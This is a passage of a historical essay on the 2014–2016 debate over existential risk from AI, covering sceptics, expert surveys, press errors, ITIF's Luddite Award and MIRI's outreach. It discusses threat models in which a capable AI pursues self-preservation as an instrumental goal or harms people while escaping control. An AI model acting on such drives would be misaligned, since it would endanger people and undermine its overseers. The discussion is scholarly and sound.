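Several of the same people also argued that computers have no desires of their own, and so no motive to harm anyone. This argument would hold even if powerful machines were close.

Brooks illustrated this with the Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum cleaner, which he thought might have more volition than any other robot in the world. It sets out on schedule, avoids stairs and circles over a dirty patch until the patch is clean. But it has no concept of people, so it treats a person in its way like any other obstacle. Brooks meant this to be reassuring. It is reassuring in a vacuum cleaner, but a much more capable machine that treated people only as obstacles is almost exactly what Muehlhauser had warned about. Such a machine could do great harm without any of the understanding of human motives that Brooks said an evil machine would need.

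LeCun made a subtler version of the argument in Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. Unlike Brooks, he expected advanced machines to have something like emotions, arising from basic drives and the anticipation of reward. But he saw no reason why those drives should include jealousy, greed or self-preservation. Machines would not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them", and he couldn't see why anyone would. This is a good response to the films, but not to the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which self-preservation follows from almost any goal. Designers would have to choose the drives with that in mind, and safety researchers were proposing more or less to work out how.

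Mark Bishop, a professor at Goldsmiths in London, went furthest, since he thought that computers could never match the whole of the human mind. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he wrote that Hawking was "both wrong and right at the same time", and that Hawking was wrong about the singularity.

Bishop uses Searle's Chinese room argument and his own argument about consciousness, "Dancing with Pixies". The second argument supposes that a robot becomes conscious because its computer runs a certain program. On a particular occasion, running the program just means passing through a particular series of states. Any physical object, such as a rock, also passes through a series of states, and one can pair each state of the rock with a state of the computer in a table. If going through the series is enough for consciousness, the rock is conscious too, and so is everything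 else. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program produces consciousness.

Bishop's remaining reason, the only one that bears directly on what machines can do, comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, while a machine confined to the system can't. Bishop admits that critics have attacked this argument "extensively and vociferously". A standard reply is that we know the statement is true only if we know the system is consistent, and often we can't know that.

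Bishop infers from these arguments that there is a "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. He also infers that a robot that can't form its own goals has no basis for subjugating mankind unless its engineers program it to. The second claim has the same problem as Brooks's, because an engineer can supply a goal whose consequences nobody intended.

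Bishop thought Hawking was right that autonomous machines could threaten humanity's existence, but he attributed the danger to what he called artificial stupidity. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print book about flies was listed at $23,698,655.93, though neither was designed to set such a price. Bishop feared a similar interaction between armed robots on the Korean border, backed by nuclear weapons. He disagreed with Bostrom about whether machines could become more intelligent than people, but agreed that they could harm people without being hostile.

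### "Actual AI researchers"

Journalists who collected these remarks often focused more on who was speaking than on the reasoning. Fusion presented Ng as someone who builds AI systems for a living and could hardly bear to listen to people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Brooks complained about worriers who were "in tech but not AI". After Gates said on Reddit that he was concerned too, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) contrasted him with "genuine" researchers. *Fortune*'s *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) contrasted scientists with the big names of technology. In May the writer Ramez Naam asked what "actual AI researchers" thought. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) lists Littman and three of his peers as Naam's answer.

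The credentials objection was fair when applied to Musk and Hawking, who had mostly asserted the danger without arguing for it. Readers had to rely on their judgement, so it mattered whether they knew the subject. Galanos later made the same complaint in a study of "expanding experts". The objection was much weaker against Bostrom, who had published his reasoning, and it failed as a claim about the whole field because Russell, who had co-written an AI textbook used by about 1,200 universities, was also worried. Critics who told readers to defer to AI researchers had to explain his concern.

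In May 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged under that name, published a longer reply, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex. It lists researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about a singularity in the near future. He counted only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or respected scientists at big companies. Ten living researchers qualified, and he added Turing and Good. Besides Russell, the list includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward. People at MIRI and FLI helped Alexander, and within days Krakovna (2015) recommended the list on FLI's site in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*.

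The list shows that the concern wasn't confined to outsiders, but not how common it was, and it mixes different opinions. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humanity and welcomed the prospect. Andrew Davison of Imperial College London wrote that he took the singularity seriously, and that he was going "out on a limb in the proper scientific circles" by saying so. He offered little opinion on whether it would be good.

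Alexander didn't want a contest between lists. He thought both camps largely agreed that nobody should panic or ban research, and that a few bright people should start on the early parts of the problem. LeCun had told IEEE, the engineers' association, that the singularity was "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Asked to clarify, he said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for thought, precautions and guidelines, much as bioethics panels met before genetic engineering was common. He added that, as Bengio had written, "we have quite a bit of time". Alexander concluded that the camps disagreed about when to prepare, and that the answer depended on whether AI would improve slowly enough for people to deal with problems as they arose.

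This is partly persuasive, but it slightly understates the disagreement. Ng did not want to be on the committee, and Brooks called the worry a waste of time. It also matters whether a field regards a problem as a job for a few people or as an urgent priority.

One of Alexander's readers objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as optimists about life on Mars are more likely to study Mars. Alexander answered that critics couldn't dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader replied that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically possible, but it is a reason to look at the arguments, and it doesn't support the researchers who said there was nothing to fear.

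Russell wrote that senior people in the field who had "never publicly evinced any concern" were privately thinking that they needed to take the issue very seriously. His account is second-hand, and he was an advocate who advised both CSER and FLI. But if he was right, counting public statements understated the concern, and some researchers were already choosing to keep quiet.

### Asking the experts

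Both sides argued over a survey of researchers' views by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how likely various long-run effects on humanity were.

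| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of "existential catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
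| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The last group's answers are the ones Muehlhauser had passed on. The overall figures look more alarming because about two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences organised or hosted by Müller or Bostrom and who knew who was asking. Researchers in the two technical groups rated a catastrophe less than half as likely as the others did. Even so, one would expect a figure lower than 8% from people who regarded the whole idea as science fiction.

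People who think a question is silly tend not to answer it, so Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied to their survey, and got three more answers. The dates in these weren't later, but three answers are too few to draw a conclusion from. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

*What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, a Slashdot post by DaveS7 (2015), quotes the *Epoch Times* as reporting that 18% of the experts believed a superintelligence would unleash an existential catastrophe. The newspaper misread the figure, which is the average of the probabilities the experts gave. That average could come from 170 people who each said 18%, or from about 31 who were certain of disaster and 139 who ruled it out, so it doesn't show how many experts expected a catastrophe.

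Müller and Bostrom also cite a poll that the computer scientist Donald Michie took of 67 British and American colleagues and published in 1973, some forty years before Musk and Hawking spoke. Experts were already split. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine "takeover" called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Etzioni ran his own poll in March 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the main American AI society sent one question to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and important contributions, and 80 replied. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under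 the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was annoyed to be counted among the unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about dates, not threats. He had declared that 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred that anyone who expected a longer wait saw no danger. They wrote that by the same reasoning we should ignore climate change.

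Dafoe and Russell were right about this. The category "more than 25 years" also covers both someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expects it in 2900, so the poll doesn't separate Ng's view from Bostrom's. Its most informative result is that a quarter of the fellows said "never".

The claim that more than half of the most-cited researchers gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome was based on a small sample. Only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

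Etzioni had also argued that predictions of doom ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. Dafoe and Russell answered that engineers who study meltdowns aren't ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. To show that confident dismissals can be wrong, they cited Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 called the extraction of energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reply to "hundreds of years", but it is only one case, and a skeptic could cite a failed promise from AI's own history in response.

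In a 2016 response printed below Dafoe and Russell's article, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He had also apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. Etzioni agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

A larger survey of machine-learning researchers the next year found the same mix of worry and calm. Respondents gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, but Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) points out that they disagreed about whether this made the problem important to work on. Perhaps many of them, like Ng, didn't rule the danger out but couldn't see what to do about it.

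### What to do about the press

Mainstream researchers disliked the headlines as much as FLI did. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at Bristol, contributed to *Robotics* (2015), a *Nature* feature in which four researchers discussed the risks of intelligent machines. In the title of her piece, she urged colleagues to shape the debate and not shy from it. She published a longer version on Robohub (2015), the robotics site she had co-founded.

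Her example was her own work on simulating nanoparticles to treat cancer. After an article about it titled "Hunting as a pack" appeared, a colleague wrote to her, worried that the public would think of nanobots taking over the world. She thought the article was good and only the title was hype. She said this happened all the time, and that experts usually blamed the media. "Often the reaction is to stop communicating with the public altogether," she wrote. Meanwhile, policymakers were considering laws against hypothetical technology, and roboticists were explaining at dinner parties that they weren't building a Terminator.

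Hauert's is the clearest statement from the time that lurid coverage drove experts into silence, but she had no figures, and she was describing people who build robots and fear that the public will find their work sinister. Safety researchers have almost the opposite problem, because they do want people to worry, but about something such coverage gets wrong. Hauert gave more practical reasons why more experts didn't write for the public. Many had never tweeted or blogged, they were short of time, and it takes years to build a following. She recommended training and recognition for scientists who communicate, and suggested that every funding agency give 0.1% of its money to a shared effort.

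Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, wanted AI researchers to emphasise AI's benefits to society "rather than dwell merely on the possible safety and security issues". In July 2015 he spoke on a panel about who speaks for AI at IJCAI, a leading international AI conference. In *Don't think of a Killer Robot* (Kambhampati 2015), he marvels at how fast the press had gone from "AI has been a disappointment" to "AI is going to take over". He blamed people outside AI and exaggerated reporting, but also his own community. Much of that week's coverage of the conference was about the open letter on autonomous weapons, which AI researchers had written. The organisers of the next year's conference had deliberately chosen "Human-Aware AI" as its theme, although he thought a theme about stopping AI's risks would have suited the media better.

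Kambhampati didn't ask anyone to be silent. He thought a professional society should help its members, lawmakers and the public debate every side of a question, not take positions for them. Still, a young researcher in the audience considering work on safety would have heard that talk of risk was a public relations problem for the field. Ng's joke could have had a similar effect. This pressure comes from colleagues, who decide about jobs and papers, and it would have existed even if newspapers had never printed pictures of the Terminator.

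### Who changed their minds

LeCun and Ng have kept to their views. In April 2017 LeCun still said that researchers were decades away from matching human intelligence (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). He has since argued that language models like the one behind ChatGPT won't reach that level, and he left Facebook's parent company at the end of 2025 to work on a different approach. Ng reacted to the warnings of 2023 much as he had to those of 2015. That December he described giving GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, then telling it to cut carbon emissions and pointing out that people cause most of them. He never got it to use the function, and took this as a sign that such fears were overblown.

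Unlike LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, later issued warnings themselves. Neither had mocked the warnings in 2015. Hinton told *The New Yorker*, for its profile of Bostrom, that he didn't expect human-level machines before 2070, and he was pessimistic about how governments would use them. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more: "Obviously, I no longer think that." The same month he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, who had thought in 2015 that there was plenty of time, now chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by some thirty governments, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit to build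 safer AI.

Both men changed their minds because of what the systems could do, and mostly because they now expected human-level machines sooner, whereas the philosophical arguments had been available since 2014. This fits Alexander's guess that the dispute was about timing. It also makes the credentials objection harder to apply, because by 2023 the most eminent researchers in deep learning disagreed with one another.

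## The 2015 Luddite Award

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) gave its annual Luddite Award to people who had warned of an AI apocalypse. Researchers such as Ng and Brooks dismissed the warnings partly to protect their own field, whereas ITIF wanted to defend new technology in general and was trying to reach legislators and officials.

### The think tank and its prize

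Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in Washington in 2006 and was still its president ten years later. His staff write reports, testify to legislators and advise officials. ITIF calls innovation "almost always a force for good" in its statement of principles and argues that policy should nearly always err on the side of encouraging it. It also wants governments to pay for research, and takes some credit for the research money in the American stimulus act of 2009. The warnings irritated Atkinson partly because he thought they would make research funding harder to get.

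Corporations, foundations and individuals fund ITIF. ProPublica's *Information Technology And Innovation Foundation*, a summary of its tax filings, lists revenue of $3.42 million for the year to February 2016, almost all of it from contributions, but doesn't identify the donors. According to the database LittleSis, a trade association for technology companies gave ITIF $199,015 between 2011 and 2014, less than 2% of its revenue over roughly those years. A decade later, ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, the AI company Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX among the donors of more than $10,000. Some critics of the award assumed that technology companies were behind it. They may have been right about the funding, but a recent list can't show who paid in 2015, and the source of the money doesn't determine whether Atkinson's argument was correct.

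The prize was in its second year. In January 2015 ITIF (2015) had named ten "neo-Luddites" of 2014, including the National Rifle Association, for opposing smart guns, and pundits who claimed that robots were killing jobs. The public voted for Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas, which had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to consumers. The 2015 award, which mocked Musk, therefore followed one that had defended his company.

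Atkinson compared modern opponents of technology to Ned Ludd, who he said wanted to smash looms and halt industrial progress. This description fits the historical Luddites poorly. They were skilled textile workers who used the technology of their day, as Fortune (2023) points out, and they opposed the industrialists who were destroying their way of life.

### The debate of June 2015

On 30 June, six months before announcing the nominees, ITIF held a debate on superintelligent machines in Washington. In the invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (ITIF, 2015), the organisers listed three of that year's films about digital villains and asked if the sky was really falling. Atkinson spoke alongside Stuart Russell, Nate Soares (who had succeeded Muehlhauser as MIRI's executive director), Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University and the roboticist Ronald Arkin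 of Georgia Tech. ITIF can't have been trying to rig the discussion, because Russell sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and both he and Veloso had FLI grants, as Krakovna (2015) noted in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*.

Atkinson told the panel that AI would alleviate poverty and cure diseases, and that the country should double or triple AI research. He thought talk of an apocalypse worked against this. InsideSources reports that he scolded his fellow panellists for earlier statements that would "suggest to policymakers and suggest to the media that we could all die". FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* adds that he accused some of them of advocating Luddism.

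Soares replied that even a 5% chance of AI wiping out the human race would be "a huge frickin' deal". With about 7.4 billion people alive, that is about 370 million expected deaths. Soares had put the 5% as a hypothetical, and Atkinson could still have asked where it came from. Soares also denied asking anyone to stop. He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them conform to human goals.

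Russell compared AI research to driving towards a cliff. He said that everyone in the field was working on pieces of general intelligence, that success would take the human race over the edge, and that researchers were hoping to run out of petrol first. He wanted the field to change direction. The hard part was giving machines the right goals, since people disagree about values.

Veloso doubted that general intelligence was coming at all. She expected the football-playing robots of 2050 to be unable to scramble an egg or walk down a corridor. She also thought ordinary policy could handle the dangers of technology, pointing out that texting causes car accidents but nobody proposes removing it from phones. This approach works for dangers that people can correct after the first accidents. Russell, however, had compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change because he thought its damage might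 become irreversible at some point. If he was right, rules written after the first accident would be too late.

Arkin worried about his own profession. "We are an arrogant crew," he said, and he wanted people outside science to have a say. Afterwards he suggested that researchers applying to the National Science Foundation should have to explain the social implications of their work, though without an ethics panel to judge the explanations.

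The panel's guesses about when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years. But *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (McQuinn, 2015), ITIF's own account of the event, reports that the speakers generally agreed that researchers should work on making machines perform as designed. Atkinson said that safety work should already be happening, but he objected to "harping" on the threat in public.

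Soares conceded that journalists tended to sensationalise the subject, and complained that he could hardly get into a news story without "two pictures of the Terminator" beside him. The next day McQuinn ended his summary by joking that Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films, would probably agree with the panel. CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) took its headline from Russell's comparison, though it also described at length Veloso's robots, which guide visitors round her campus and deliver snacks.

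### Two entries about AI

On 21 December 2015 ITIF announced ten nominees for the second award and opened an online poll. Two concerned separate AI issues. The other eight included Ohio, for banning red light cameras, and the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels.

| | "Alarmists tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse" | "Advocates seek a ban on 'killer robots'" |
|---|---|---|
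| People ITIF named | Musk, Hawking, Gates, Bostrom | Hawking, Noam Chomsky |
| The danger | Future machines that surpass people and escape their control | Weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding |
| When | Uncertain, probably decades away | "Within years, not decades" |
| What the people wanted | Mainly more research on safety | An international ban |
| ITIF's objection | Fear will reduce support for AI research | Robots would spare soldiers, and perhaps civilians |

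ITIF was responding partly to an open letter that Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh launched on 28 July 2015 at the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires. FLI helped to organise the letter, though the campaign against killer robots was older. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that if any major power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race was virtually inevitable. It said that because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, they would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators, as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter does not mention superintelligence or human extinction. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) gave an early total of 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics, and the count on the letter's page later reached 34,378.

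Atkinson replied that robots would keep soldiers out of danger and that engineers might be able to program them to attack only enemy combatants. The signatories had already acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that owns the machines, but wrote that it also makes going to war easier. Like Atkinson, they feared a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI, but they expected the weapons to cause it.

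The *Guardian* report *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (Price, 2015) quotes ITIF's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". The weapons campaigners fit that definition better than the people in the apocalypse entry, because they wanted to keep a technology out of use, while the people in the apocalypse entry had mostly asked for research.

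### Atkinson's case

Atkinson's report on the nominees, excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015), described 200 years of "paranoia about evil machines" in popular culture. He predicted that frightening stories would make the public, scientists and policymakers less willing to support AI research, until the only money left was for controlling AI. No legislator, he wrote, would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". In the announcement of the result, he added that slower progress in AI would mean slower growth in productivity, jobs and wages.

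He also thought nothing offset this harm, because autonomous machines were "more like a century than a decade" away. He said this timeline "should not be debatable", so it was too early to worry about Skynet becoming self-aware.

Atkinson's political argument is a reasonable guess, but he named no grant or budget that anyone had lost because of the warnings. Washington does sometimes turn against a technology, and researchers who remembered the AI winters shared his fear. His claim about dates is weaker, because the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey had typically expected human-level machines within a few decades. He could have argued that they were wrong, but the date was plainly open to debate. His position is also in tension with what he said in June, when he agreed that safety work should start now. It is difficult to persuade funders to pay for that work without telling them what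 might go wrong.

Atkinson inaccurately wrote that in *Superintelligence* the machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us". In Bostrom's argument, people die as a side effect of a machine pursuing some unrelated goal, and a machine that could do without people would have little reason to enslave them. Price and Allen both quoted the passage without correcting it. Allen did so in *Elon Musk Nominated for Luddite Award Over “Alarmist” Views on AI*, directly below Musk's tweet recommending the book.

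### The vote

After a month of voting, ITIF announced on 19 January 2016 that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote. The announcement did not include the total number of votes.

Even with many voters, the poll would show little about public opinion. Anyone who found the page could vote, and people who thought the poll was silly presumably didn't. Voters were choosing the worst of ten ideas that ITIF had already picked, so a vote for the alarmists might only mean that the voter cared even less about electronic labels. Musk and Hawking were also by far the most famous people on the list, and most press reports about the poll focused on them. The alarmists received 27% of the vote, clearly more than the 10% each entry would have received in an even split, but 73% of voters chose something else. ITIF didn't publish a figure for the killer-robots entry, so outsiders can't tell whether voters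 distinguished it from the entry about an AI apocalypse.

"Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," Atkinson said of Musk and Hawking in ITIF's announcement, calling them pioneers of science and technology. He said it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research, but complained that Musk's talk of "summoning the demon" undid the good his money did. On this account, the award was for the effect of certain words, whatever the speakers believed. Headlines carried the label "Luddite" rather than this more careful position.

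### Which reports mixed up the entries

Several news sites wrongly reported that Musk and Hawking had received the award, or been nominated for it, because of the letter on weapons. Blum's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, at Inverse, put them in the alarmists category "for signing a letter in July". A month later, his colleague Patel's *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'* made the same mistake and counted Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the winners. Wozniak had signed the weapons letter, but ITIF's announcement didn't mention him.

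Bolton (2016) made worse errors in the *Independent* article *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He wrote that the letter on weapons had warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators, which it hadn't. He also wrote that ITIF hadn't directly named Hawking and Musk as nominees, although ITIF (2015) had named both in its December press release.

The other mistakes were more varied. Autoblog (2015) combined FLI's January and July letters into one, with the "pitfalls" of January and the thousand signatures of July. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Innovation Group Nominates Elon Musk for ‘2015 Luddite of The Year Award’* reported that Musk had pledged $1 billion to stop the spread of "autonomous robots", apparently a garbled account of OpenAI. Control Global's *Scientists rank the 10 most overhyped AI nightmare scenarios* presented the nominees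 as a scientists' ranking of AI fears, although the list included red light cameras and the ranking came from a public vote.

Reporters had some excuse for confusing the two entries, since Hawking, Musk and Russell had signed the letter on weapons, FLI hosted both letters, and ITIF listed Hawking under both entries. But Gizmodo answered each entry separately, though it made the January letter sound much more apocalyptic than it was.

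The confusion matters because supporters of the two causes wanted different things. A reader of the *Independent* could conclude that people who worried about superintelligence wanted to ban AI or were worried about armed drones. Researchers at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had spent years explaining that they did not want to ban AI and that their concern was not armed drones.

### The replies

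Russell and Tegmark (2015) responded on Christmas Eve, three days after the nominations, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory, had both warned that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. They wrote that if Turing and Wiener counted as Luddites along with Gates and Musk, "then the word has lost its meaning".

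They argued that safety research would keep AI research going. If nobody worked out how to control these systems, an accident could destroy public confidence, as the stock market "Flash Crash" had threatened to do for automated trading, and research would slow down anyway. Like Muehlhauser, they wanted to start early because the work might take decades. On weapons, they compared AI researchers to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and whose fields had continued to flourish.

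They noted that investment in AI had never been higher than in the two years of the debate, and that the billion dollars for OpenAI came partly from one of ITIF's supposed Luddites. This is good evidence against a collapse in funding. It doesn't quite refute Atkinson, who was also worried about public money and could say that investment would have grown faster without the scare. The billion dollars also consisted of pledges, and none of it had yet been spent on research.

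Russell and Tegmark also weakened their reply by writing that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the "beneficial-AI agenda" in the two open letters. This was true, but ITIF's entry was for people who talked about an apocalypse, and neither letter mentioned one. Selman had signed the January letter though he was not much worried about superintelligence. Atkinson could have agreed with nearly everything in that letter, and he had more or less done so in June.

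Their most serious accusation was that Atkinson seemed to want AI researchers to hide possible risks to humanity to protect their funding. He had never put it that way, but he had told a panel of researchers that their public statements were damaging, and it is hard to see how they could have satisfied him except by saying less.

Most commentators also sided with Musk and Hawking, often on the poor grounds that men known for rockets, electric cars and black holes could not be Luddites. The nomination came out on the day SpaceX first landed a rocket after a launch into space, which made the contrast more striking. But a man can build rockets and still be wrong about AI, and Atkinson agreed that Musk wasn't personally a Luddite. These commentators reversed the credentials objection by counting Musk's fame as an engineer in favour of his opinion.

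Gizmodo argued that the billions going into AI research showed that Atkinson's fears were overstated, and it defended the right to warn of dangers "without the fear of being branded a Luddite". Patel thought that calling people Luddites got in the way of a discussion worth having now, but also that letters predicting an apocalypse fed public fear when nobody was close to building Skynet. In April 2016 the essayist Julie Wittes Schlack, writing in WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing*, admitted to knowing almost nothing about AI. She was alarmed that the belligerence of political argument was spreading into science, and she suspected financial interests behind it.

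The most thorough criticism of the prize itself was *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, which first appeared on Medium in February 2016, on the ACM Ubiquity blog run by the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. It expressed some sympathy with ITIF and agreed, for example, that fears about genetically modified food were unsupported. But it argued that the honest response to a mistaken worry was to show the mistake, and asked whether the people behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were Luddites too.

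He compared the prize, given by an organisation devoted to innovation, to the Golden Fleece Award. Senator William Proxmire gave out that award monthly from 1975 to 1988 to shame wasteful government spending, and it often went to scientific research. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, had argued that it made researchers afraid of public humiliation and so less willing to take risks.

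### Harm or publicity?

The comparison with Proxmire is the best reason to think the award might have done harm, but the two cases differ. Proxmire was a senator who voted on research budgets, so scientists on his list risked losing funding. ITIF had no power over grants, and it aimed the award at Musk and Hawking, whom a think tank's mockery was unlikely to hurt. The award could have hurt less famous people by making officials reluctant to meet them, but no one seems to have reported this happening.

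ACM Ubiquity's author thought the prize had "garnered little attention", but the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and several technology sites covered the AI entry. Their readers mostly learned that someone had called Musk a Luddite, which did little to explain superintelligence, and some were misled about which letter was involved. One exception was City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award*, which quoted Hawking's remark that the real risk was competence, not malice. That is closer to Bostrom's argument than the robot revolution in City A.M.'s December 2014 story.

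On balance, the award probably gave the warnings a little more publicity, of low quality, and did them little damage. Atkinson doesn't seem to have thought he had won. In June 2016 ITIF published a report on five "myths" about AI, which WRAL TechWire (2016) lists as jobs, stupidity, privacy, bias and, last, the extermination of humanity. A month later ITIF (2016) warned that the critics had grown so loud that policymakers were close to accepting their story as truth. Atkinson had a motive to exaggerate, because a think tank needs an opponent worth fighting, but he apparently saw no sign that the prize had shamed anyone into silence.

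## How safety organisations spoke in public, 2015–2017

Atkinson wanted people to talk less about an AI apocalypse. If mockery and lurid headlines led the safety organisations to do so, their plans and annual reviews should show a change after the summer of 2014. MIRI did cut back its outreach to the general public, but it made that decision two years before Musk's tweets.

### MIRI's retreat from outreach

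For years MIRI's main public event was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference about future technology. In mid-2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that runs courses for executives, offered to take over the conference, and MIRI provisionally decided to do less outreach if the deal went through. The deal closed that December. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that MIRI would have kept running the Summit without the deal, so it hadn't turned against publicity as such.

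In April, MIRI (2013) told its supporters that it doubted more outreach would do much good, and that FHI and CSER were taking up the work with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". It cited the press coverage of CSER in November 2012 as an example. The BBC had used a photograph of the Terminator in that coverage, but MIRI evidently thought such publicity was worth having anyway.

MIRI also moved its research towards mathematics, where it did care what academics thought. It explained that research on strategy "often fails to get much academic traction" because it is speculative and rests on assumptions many researchers don't share. A mathematician can enjoy a well-defined problem without believing that it matters for humanity's future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

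Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* shows Muehlhauser giving the same reason in October 2013 to Holden Karnofsky, later the head of Open Philanthropy, and two researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. The concern therefore predated the press coverage of 2014–2015, though it is hard from outside to separate a wish to interest academics from a fear that they would laugh.

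Muehlhauser complained that MIRI's outreach in 2013 had reached too few of the right people. He recalled that six talks for general audiences drew about 195 people in all. MIRI invited several major journalists to each of two events near San Francisco, but neither event led to a major story. He also thought that people who came because they liked future technology were a poor audience. In MIRI's early years, he wrote, their replies to Yudkowsky's basic arguments had been "akin to the output of a free association task", which resembles Yudkowsky's 2007 complaint about people who answered him with film titles.

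Muehlhauser had more success with what he called indirect outreach, which first taught people to reason well and brought up superintelligence only later. When he asked new donors and researchers how they had first heard of MIRI or its ideas, the most common answer was Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction. He also expected to publish something about *Transcendence*, because he saw the film as "a unique opportunity to direct many eyeballs to our writings".

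MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) came out on 11 June, about six weeks after the *Independent* article and before Musk's tweets. In it, MIRI announced further cuts to its outreach because it thought others were doing this well. It credited FHI, CSER and FLI with "substantial public outreach success" and noted that Russell was talking to researchers at AI conferences. MIRI had heard that AI researchers were now asking what they and their students could work on, and it wanted to have an answer.

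MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, published on 16 July 2015, had a delighted tone. It was evidently written by Soares, who mentions his trip to Washington with Russell. At the ITIF debate two weeks earlier, he had complained about appearing in news stories beside pictures of the Terminator, but he didn't mention the pictures here. He celebrated that Musk, Gates and the investor Sam Altman readily cited *Superintelligence*, and he traced some of the momentum to MIRI's early outreach. He also recalled arriving in Puerto Rico that January "expecting to field objections" from AI researchers and instead finding a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there was work to do.

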